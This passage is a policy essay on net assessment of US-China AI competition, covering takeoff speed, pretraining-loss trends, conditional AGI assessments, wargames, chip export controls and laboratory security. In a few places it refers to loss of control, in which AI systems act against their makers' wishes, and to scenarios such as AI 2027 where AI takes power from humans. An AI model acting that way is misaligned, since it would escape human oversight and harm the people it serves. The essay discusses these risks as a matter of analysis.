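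The model extrapolates from METR's measurements of task length to estimate when AI will automate coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects to such extrapolations and compares them with data on tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so capability in real work would reach each level about five doubling times later. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, capability doubles more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, and a lead of a given length is worth less than an assessor would calculate from benchmark results.

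### Bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, doubts that software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments use chips. Past progress in algorithms came while laboratories were rapidly acquiring compute, so it is hard to know how much progress a huge number of automated researchers would make without more compute.

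Suppose half of a research project's time goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding ten times as fast would speed up the project only 1.8-fold, and even AI that did them instantly would only double its speed. If waiting took a fifth of the time, the maximum speedup would be fivefold.

Some evidence suggests that the increase in output in one part of research overstates the gain in research as a whole. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain.

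Davidson and others reply that researchers could change how they work once cognitive labor became abundant. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and extrapolate from the results. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. This reply is strong for experiments that work at a small scale but weaker for the scale-dependent algorithms in Davidson's example, since a small test that showed a 1.1-fold gain might not reveal the fourfold gain available in a large run.

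For net assessment, the dispute is about which advantage matters as well as how fast takeoff would be. If Erdil is right, a few months' lead in algorithms is worth less and a lead in chips is worth more, because chips determine how many experiments a country can run.

### What the acceleration in pretraining loss shows

Data on whether progress is already speeding up would make these disputes easier to settle, and OpenAI published some on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen data before later stages of training. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale, and lower values are better.

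OpenAI released the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, seven months in the later period brought as much improvement as four years in the earlier one. A three-month lead in pretraining was therefore worth about 0.039 in log-perplexity, up from about 0.006.

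The exact multiple depends on how analysts fit the trend. METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses other weaknesses in the data. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. After GPT-4, it also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

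Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss would not be a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's graph also shows little change in loss in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously in that time.

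The two measures also give different results for 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason step by step. Under this hypothesis, progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss barely changed.

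It is also unclear why loss began to fall faster. AI might have started to speed up OpenAI's research. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated ideas and unused computing capacity in quick succession, which would bend the curve sharply even if AI had not sped up the research.

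If the speedup came from delayed work, which can arrive only once, improvement should slow when OpenAI has caught up, but if it came from growth that feeds on itself, improvement should keep getting faster. METR's two straight lines cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each line has a constant slope and the second covers less than a year.

Earlier accelerations show how a single improvement can look like the start of a takeoff. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared, while a linear trend was the best fit for the fourth. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous running thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each laboratory sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's later speedup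 need not mean that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead of its rivals for a while, and Anthropic caught up after its own acceleration. A one-time acceleration can therefore make a lead much more valuable until the follower adopts the same method.

More direct evidence of feedback would have to come from inside the laboratories. METR examined some for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. An assessor therefore has good grounds to say that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but not to choose a takeoff speed.

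### Which findings depend on the growth rate

An assessor can say who leads today, and why, without knowing how fast capability will grow. At any growth rate, more compute helps, and the leader remains ahead as long as the follower stays on the leader's path.

The answers to Marshall's other questions are less secure. The size of the problem clearly depends on the growth rate, and whether the problem is growing or shrinking may depend on it too. Before AGI, Orange gains on Green every year. Suppose AGI arrives in year 5, when Green leads by 110 to 85, and each country's growth rate then becomes proportional to its capability. If Green is 12 months from the formula's limit, Orange is about 15.5 months from it. Green's advantage grows from 1.3 to 1 at AGI's arrival to 4.5 to 1 when Green has a month left. Green's position starts to improve even though neither country has changed its policy.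 If growth stayed slow after AGI, Orange could continue to catch up.

The growth rate can also change which advantage matters most. Suppose China had a three-month lead in algorithms while the United States had nine times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, China's algorithms would be 1.26 times as efficient as American ones, which would offset little of the American compute advantage. If efficiency doubled every month, they would be eight times as efficient, which would offset nearly all of it. At that faster rate, stealing the best algorithms would help a country three months behind almost as much as a ninefold increase in chips.

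## Assessing the competition on the assumption that AGI has arrived

Most analysts who study what AGI would mean for the United States and China avoid the question of timing by making a conditional assessment, in which they assume that an event has happened and ask what follows. The method is older than AI. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee didn't have to predict whether any of the wars it imagined would start, because the government wanted to know how a war would go if it came.

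### The CNAS report

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, does not judge whether or when AGI will emerge. He applies "informed speculation" based on the history of US-China competition and international relations.

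Stokes begins with China today, using four "lenses" to interpret whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that a messy mix of all four describes China best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. This diagnosis requires no assumption about AGI's arrival. It is also more cautious than the Special Competitive Studies Project's view that China is better organized to pursue AGI.

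Stokes then proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more control over the information that reaches people around the world
3. new military capabilities
4. loss of control, or misalignment on a large scale, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes
5. downstream political effects

A state can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it. Loss of control could hurt the country that built AGI first, so an assessor should not assume AGI is an asset for whoever has it. For some dangers, comparing the two sides may not help much. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes another CNAS report, in which Daniel Remler argues that advanced Chinese systems threaten American security however far ahead American systems are. Remler wants policymakers to stop thinking of AI as a race.

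Stokes's main conclusion is that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Its owner would have to turn a technical capability into wealth, power and influence, which requires an AGI that can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that could plan a factory as well as the best engineers, but cost ten times as much, would add little to national power. Stokes thinks the conversion could sometimes be unworkable. The slow-changing advantages, such as capable administration and a large electricity supply, could therefore matter after AGI arrives even if they did little to produce it.

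Stokes follows the choices facing both governments through four successive phases, without dating them. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to reaching it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. During the third phase, the state without AGI might try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes suggests that such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

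Unlike Marshall's assessors, Stokes recommends actions, nine in all. Some apply only in a particular phase, such as preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Others apply now, such as keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI. But Stokes also advises the government to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, which requires some view of when AGI is likely to come.

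### How much power AGI would bring

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, RAND's Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to a million computer programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, is based on a paper with Joel Predd. The five problems are that AGI might suddenly produce "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction, create artificial entities that themselves threaten security, and make relations between states less stable.

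This list covers dangers to the United States, while CNAS's mechanisms apply equally to both competitors. The mechanisms are therefore more useful for net assessment, but they do not single out terrorists and other non-state groups. RAND also published scenarios in 2025 about how AGI might affect the rise and fall of nations. In these scenarios, the outcome depends heavily on how centralized AGI development is, and in some of them no country ends up ahead.

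The sharpest disagreement is over the first two of Mitre's problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "will have a decisive military advantage". He thinks a country could keep the military balance if it fell behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not if it fell behind in superintelligence.

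James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the best case against this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To undo this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that completely disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defense.

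A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of complete success would be only 37 percent. AGI might raise the reliability of each step to 99.99 percent, which would raise the chance of complete success to 90 percent. But the attacker could not check that figure, and the enemy could make the task harder with decoys. Similarly, a state could get around even a perfect missile defense by smuggling in nuclear devices or sending them by sea.

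Assessors may not know what a system smarter than they are could do. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects the arrival of such a system to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, leaving today's concepts of little use. Fearon instead starts with the system's limits. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a coin toss that a general made in private, or make a point forecast of a war that depended on countless unseen interactions. It would also struggle to make large organizations change quickly. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests.

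These limits are loose, and Fearon admits that mind control, for example, would defeat most of his counterarguments. Still, they shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that AGI would be decisive, who should explain how it would overcome a submarine at sea.

Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory of less than vital interest, for example by improving targeting early in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A state that could disable its enemy's military networks while keeping its own secure might gain a great deal, at least in the short run. But Fearon thinks AGI would probably favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, which also assumes that AGI has arrived, Weisiger (2025) similarly finds that AGI would bring military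 advantages but that analysts can easily overstate them.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than actual capabilities. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders who expected a rival's AGI to threaten their state's survival might attack the rival's data centers, chip factories or researchers, even if the expectation was wrong. Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the potential attacker. An assessor therefore needs to know what Chinese and American leaders think AGI will do, and can investigate this today.

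### Dates that remain in the analysis

The volume's editors did not impose a definition of AGI, and the contributors assume very different arrival dates. The table shows how much each argument depends on its assumed date.

| Author | Arrival of AGI | Main argument | Importance of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | The long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger | Large, since a longer wait is more dangerous |
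| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on computers | Unrestrained competition leads developers to cut corners on safety | Large, since fast progress leaves less time for safeguards |
| James Fearon | No date | AGI will not end vulnerability to nuclear attack | Small, though a short wait might cause panic |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s, with several more years for wide adoption | Leaders' beliefs determine whether they attack | Smaller than that of beliefs |
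| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Leading states and companies could agree to keep military and civilian AI distinguishable | Small |

Fearon's argument is mainly about the world after AGI arrives and hardly uses a date. Kreps and Brundage write mainly about the approach to AGI, where the length of the wait is part of the problem, and they disagree about speed. Kreps thinks a fast and fairly transparent race could be safer, because governments would spend less time guessing about each other's capabilities. Brundage thinks speed encourages the corner-cutting that causes accidents. Conditional assessment therefore seems to work better for CNAS's third and fourth phases than for the first two.

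Even a net assessment that assumes AGI has arrived may need an assumption about takeoff speed. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for the leader to reshape the international order. But if capability doubles every month, a three-month lead is an eightfold advantage, so a short gap is reassuring only if capability grows fairly slowly during it.

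Another way to handle the date is to assume that AGI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, without claiming that it will. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed answering strategic questions about transformative AI this way in 2022 and called it "nearcasting". The analyst can then use real companies, chip supplies and laws instead of inventing them. For the United States and China, a nearcast would start from the present American advantage in compute and a lead in models of somewhere between weeks and nine months.

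Nearcasts go out of date quickly. One written in August 2022, when Karnofsky introduced the idea, would not have included the controls that the United States placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China that October.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead attaches dates to events. In its story, China steals the weights of a leading American model in February 2027, and AI soon takes over most of the work of AI research. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the American developer slows down. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, but even in a scenario that turns out to be wrong, dates allow two useful checks that undated phases do not. A writer who puts a theft in one month and a breakthrough in another has to work out how many chips each side would have by then, and whether either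 could build a data center in the time available. Readers can also compare the story with events as they happen.

Readers may mistake a single detailed scenario for a prediction, or prepare for that scenario alone. An assessor could reduce this risk by writing a second scenario in which AGI arrives much later.

### Putting people through the scenarios

Marshall's analysts used wargames to explore their scenarios, and several organizations now do the same for AGI. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the president's most senior security advisers. Each scenario presents both an immediate crisis and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future" (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.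 The players work out what the crisis means and then recommend a response.

Girven, who describes the program for RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios over about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders logged more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour game. RAND has since expanded the program, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

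Because the designers supply the crisis, players can diagnose it without first agreeing on a timeline. Their recommendations may still depend on the timeline, since a program that takes three years to build is little help if the next crisis comes in a year.

Some of the games produced lists of things the government lacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better monitoring of proliferation, stronger biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Most of these would also be useful against a natural epidemic or an ordinary spy, so the case for them does not depend entirely on AGI.

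In *Intelligence Rising*, an older tabletop game, players represent AI developers as well as states such as the United States and China. Its facilitators concluded from 43 games over four years that races between the players were destabilizing, that cooperation between states was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments. The last finding complicates an assessment that treats each country as a single competitor. Mueller makes the related point that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by a private American laboratory.

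Governments have taken part in other exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recruited members of two US House committees to play Washington in an exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks, set in 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent might reduce mirror-imaging, because its moves are based on Chinese sources instead of an American player's idea of China. But past operations may be a poor guide to how China would behave once AGI existed.

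These games are better evidence about people than about AGI. The designers decide what the technology can do, so a game in which AGI breaks every network is not evidence of whether a real AGI could. How often players start a war doesn't give the probability of a real one, because they won't suffer the consequences. Even findings about the players need more runs than some scenarios have had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs. If groups were equally likely to accept or reject an option, all four would accept it one time in sixteen by chance. The games are most useful for finding decisions that nobody has prepared for, and one run can be enough for that.

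### Where the assumption fails

A conditional assessment describes how serious a problem would be if AGI arrived, but officials also need to know how likely AGI is to arrive before they can set priorities. Suppose they can prepare for only one of two dangers over the next five years. The first would do 100 units of harm, but only if AGI arrives in that time, and the second would do 30 units whether or not it arrives. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving, the expected harm from the first danger is 20 units, so officials should prepare for the second. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected harm from the first is 50 units, and they should prepare for that one instead.

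The reaction to the CNAS report shows how easily readers lose sight of the assumption. Wilkins wrote that Stokes started from the premise that AGI was inevitable, although Stokes had explicitly declined to judge whether it would come. Much of the coverage was about possible military strikes on Chinese data centers. The Chinese news site 观察者网 objected, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), that the report had turned a technological hypothesis into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

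Stokes's published recommendation is milder. He wants officials to rehearse the circumstances in which the United States might act to keep China from building AGI, and the means it might use. But the objection has some merit. A preventive strike would take place before China had AGI, while its arrival was still an assumption. To justify a strike, a government would have to estimate how likely China was to succeed soon and how much harm would follow. A conditional assessment can help estimate the harm, but not the likelihood.

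The phases may also be hard to recognize. Stokes concedes that they could blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials and experts thought the important capabilities would probably emerge unevenly and piecemeal. The speakers also defined AGI differently. One meant millions of programmers limited only by compute, another meant a machine for deception on a scale that would leave governments in a "fog of war", and a third meant a system that could greatly accelerate AI research. If one country had the first of these and its rival had the second, neither would clearly be in the lead.

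Secrecy could make matters worse. Suppose one country reaches AGI three months before the other, and the follower's intelligence agencies need four months to confirm it. The period in which only one country had AGI would end a month before the follower confirmed that it had begun. Kreps notes that AI has no visible equivalent of missile counts, because much of its progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters.

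An assessor can deal with gradual arrival by replacing the assumption that AGI has arrived with narrower ones. One assessment might assume that AI can carry out major cyberattacks without human help, and another that it does most AI research. These conditions are easier to define and recognize than AGI, and the two countries can meet them in different orders. Secrecy is harder to deal with, but the assessor can ask how each government would behave if it were wrong about whether its rival had AGI.

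Uncertainty about the arrival date is a bigger problem when the world is changing in other ways. In the example of Green and Orange, Green is ahead if AGI arrives in year 5 and Orange if it arrives in year 20. An assessor who assumes that AGI has arrived still has to choose which year's figures to use. Using today's strengths, as a nearcast does, amounts to assuming an early arrival. Over twenty years, China might build a chip industry to match its electricity supply, and its rivalry with the United States could change. Mueller finds it remarkable that so many people predict breathtaking technological change while assuming that relations between Beijing and Washington will stay as they are.

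A paper from OpenAI on international security has the same difficulty. It avoids predicting timelines but considers what would happen if military science advanced by a century every decade. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was deployed, military science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This comparison depends on the acceleration starting soon. If it started in the 2050s, the submarines would already have been at sea for years, and the navy would face a different problem.

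The remedy is to repeat the assessment for an early and a late arrival, which requires a few possible dates but no probabilities. This adds work, since two dates, two takeoff speeds and two possible leaders make eight cases. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes eight possible worlds, and warns that strategies for AI often rest on unstated assumptions about whether breakthroughs compound and how easily rivals can copy them. An assessor can reduce the number of cases by dropping any distinction that does not change the findings. For example, Fearon's conclusion about invading a nuclear power should be much the same in most of the eight.

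### Whether arrival would settle the competition

Both endings of *AI 2027* settle the competition. In one, AI systems take power from humans on both sides, and in the other the United States becomes dominant. CNAS's fourth phase, in which both countries have AGI, implies that the competition can continue. The difference comes from assumptions about how fast the leader pulls away and whether the follower can catch up.

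The economic effect of a lead in AGI depends heavily on its length. Another RAND study is about when an early lead becomes lasting economic dominance instead of a temporary gain. If AGI raises annual growth from 3 to 10 percent, a country that has it nine months before its rival gains about 5 percent in relative size, too little to decide the competition. A five-year lead gives it 39 percent, enough to reverse many comparisons between the two economies. Much faster growth would make even nine months important, but it would also require building factories, power plants and robots faster than any economy has so far.

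*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A follower that expected the leader to dominate it might turn to sabotage rather than wait. Sabotage could keep the lead from becoming decisive, but it would risk starting a war.

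*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests a less dangerous way to live with a rival's progress. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, which would make attacking it less attractive. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces more stable by ensuring they could survive a first strike. The strategy makes most sense if the competition will continue, since surviving an attack would do little for a country that had already lost for good.

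Whether the competition can still be treated as endless after AGI arrives probably differs from one part of it to another. Marshall could treat the arms competition with the Soviet Union as endless for planning purposes, and Fearon's argument supports a similar premise about the survival of the United States and China as nuclear powers. But a temporary advantage might decide a war over Taiwan, and the result could be very hard to reverse. Economic size falls between these two cases, since an overtaken country can keep growing and may later catch up. Loss of control over AGI could end the competition without a winner.

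## Testing whether a decision depends on the arrival date

Officials have to choose programs before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. An assessor can check whether the date matters to a particular choice by listing the options, scoring each one for an early and a late arrival, and comparing the scores. If one option is better in both cases, diagnosis is enough to choose it, and nobody has to estimate how likely early arrival is. If the ranking reverses, somebody has to make that estimate, and officials who choose without discussing the date make it implicitly.

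The test is compatible with Marshall's rule against recommending actions. An assessor can report that one program is better if the chance of early arrival is above a certain figure, and leave the choice to the official.

Each decision needs its own definition of "early." For a data center that takes two years to build, AGI arrives early if it comes within two years. For a program to train engineers, early might mean within ten years.

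### A worked example

Suppose a government can pay for a near-term program, such as emergency defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks, or a long-term program, such as training engineers. It can also split the money between them. The invented scores in the table show how much each option would improve the country's position.

| Option | Early arrival | Late arrival | Expected score if early arrival has a 10% chance | 40% chance | 70% chance |
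|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term program | 10 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Long-term program | 2 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Mixture | 7 | 6.5 | 6.55 | 6.7 | 6.85 |

If p is the probability of early arrival, the near-term program's expected score is 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p. The long-term program's is 2p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 6p. The two are equal when 13p = 5, so the break-even probability is 5/13, or about 0.38.

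The mixture has an expected score of 6.5 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of early arrival. It beats the long-term program when p is above 3/13 (about 0.23) and the near-term program when p is below 7/13 (about 0.54). An official who puts p at 30 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree on the mixture without a more precise estimate.

The mixture does well because its scores are higher than the averages of the two programs' scores, which are 6 and 5.5. This would happen if the first money spent on each program did the most good. If the mixture scored 6 and 5.5, all three options would tie at 5/13, and the mixture would never be the single best choice. If each program needed a minimum amount of money to work, splitting the budget could be worse than funding either one alone.

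CNAS recommends a mixture when it advises the government to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI. On the scores used here, that would be good advice only for someone who puts the chance of early arrival between about 23 and 54 percent.

The thresholds depend on the scores. If the cyber defenses stayed useful for decades, the near-term program might score 6 instead of 3 after a late arrival. It would then beat the long-term program whenever p was above 0.2, and the mixture would never be the best choice. If the near-term program's late-arrival score rose above 8, it would be better whether AGI arrived early or late, so the decision would not depend on p.

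The scores can also differ between people who face the same choice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers how researchers and philanthropists could best reduce the risk that AI takes power from humans. It weighs the probability of each arrival date against how much a person could achieve if that date were correct. Researchers who can start immediately probably achieve the most if AI fully automates AI research by about 2027. Funders may achieve more if this happens nearer 2035, because it takes years to find good uses for very large sums.

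### What a better forecast is worth

If early arrival has a 40 percent chance, the mixture is the best choice, with an expected score of 6.7. An official who could learn the date in advance would choose the near-term program if arrival were early and the long-term program if it were late, for an expected score of 8.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.1 points, which is the most any forecast could be worth.

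Many forecasts would be worth much less. A study that could only move the estimate from 40 percent to 30 or 50 percent has no value for this decision, because the official would choose the mixture either way. A study with equal chances of moving it to 10 or 70 percent is worth 0.95 points, because the official would then change programs. Calculating the thresholds before commissioning a forecast shows how precise the forecast has to be. Sometimes it also shows that the money would be better spent checking the scores.

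### Chip export controls

How tightly the United States should control exports of AI chips to China seems to depend on timing more clearly than any other choice. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, and expanded them in 2023 and 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The original controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the later popularity of these ideas can only have influenced the expansions.

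The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains how the ranking could reverse. If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, controls could limit China's ability to use advanced AI on a large scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips. The controls would then have cost American companies revenue and made China independent sooner. China would also rely less on Taiwan's chip factories while the United States still needed them, so Beijing might think it had less to lose from a war over Taiwan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and supported strong controls. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubted that they would work over a longer period.

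The natural dividing line is the date when China can make enough good chips of its own, rather than two years or ten. If China needs twelve years to do that, the controls could still help the United States when AGI arrives in year eight. The assessor therefore has to compare two uncertain dates, and can learn something about China's date by studying its factories.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the same reasoning in February to defend looser controls. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that his administration would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A rule issued in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Among the conditions, the government would receive 25 percent of the sale price, and China could buy at most half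 as many H200s as American customers bought. American companies would also have stronger chips that China could not buy.

Brookings based its conclusion on a claim that AI progress had reached a plateau. That claim was soon outdated, as models improved rapidly during 2026. The structure of the argument still holds, but a reader who accepts it now has a reason to favor tighter controls.

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that export controls on chips do little if AGI arrives soon and much more if it arrives late, which reverses the usual view. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, or 2 percent of China's total, so China could match them by concentrating its chips in one laboratory. But by 2030 a single leading model might require millions.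 A run using three million chips would take 65 percent of the Chinese stock Harithas estimated for 2025.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. If AGI arrived early, China might have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run it widely, as Parrack's estimate of a seventeenfold American advantage suggests. The disagreement about late arrival is harder to resolve because it depends on whether Chinese chip production grows faster than the number of chips needed for a leading model, and on whether China learns to build good AI with fewer chips. A better estimate of AGI's arrival date would not answer either question.

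Chips may not matter much if progress is gradual. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* predicts that AI will spread everywhere long before faster economic growth gives any country a decisive advantage. How quickly each country adopts AI would then matter more than who makes the chips.

The choice may be easier if controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines are considered separately. New chips can affect a country's AI within a year or two, once a company has installed them and trained a model. Restrictions on chipmaking machines take several years to have much effect, so they contribute little before an early arrival. But they directly delay the Chinese self-sufficiency that makes a late arrival dangerous. A government that expected a late arrival could sell China more chips, to weaken demand for Chinese ones, while still restricting the machines. A government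 that expected an early arrival would also withhold the chips. The case for restricting machines therefore depends less on the arrival date than the case for restricting chips, provided that the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, cooperate.

### Security at AI laboratories

The decision to protect AI laboratories against theft depends less on the arrival date, because basic protection is better than none whether AGI arrives soon or late. If it arrives soon, a thief who took a model's weights could erase a lead of several months just when that lead was most valuable. If it arrives late, weights stolen today will be obsolete, but trained security staff and secure buildings will still be useful.

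Very strict security may be different, because isolated computers and restrictions on sharing ideas slow research down. If they slow it by 10 percent, a laboratory would lose about two and a half months of progress over two years and a year and a half over fifteen. A country with a three-month lead would still be ahead if AGI arrived early but not if it arrived late. However, a laboratory can relax its rules later, so it can decide whether to adopt them this year without forecasting the next fifteen.

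The ease of copying AI may matter more than timing. In a piece republished by Kritik Bakış, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and the researcher Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Where copying is hard, they want models and data centers protected whether or not AI is heading for superintelligence. Where copying is easy, China is racing, and superintelligence is not coming, they think secrecy would achieve little and the United States might do better to license or give away safe versions of its systems. But theft makes copying easier, so which of these worlds exists depends partly on security.

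Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in 2025 looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whatever the timeline. The options that followed included government capacity to test advanced models, contingency plans, and a system for developers to report incidents. These actions probably pass the test, because they cost little compared with data centers or weapons. A more expensive measure could be useful on every timeline and still be a mistake if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

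### Research, adoption and the marathon argument

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the United States should treat AI competition with China as long-term and concentrate on adopting AI quickly instead of racing to build an AGI that might never exist. They propose AI training throughout the government, billions of dollars for procurement, better data systems and more computing power for university researchers.

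Their case depends partly on dates, since they thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon and expected the competition to last a generation. They wrote that models in 2025 still reasoned shallowly and lacked long-term memory, and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. This part of their case is weaker now because AI has improved much faster than they expected.

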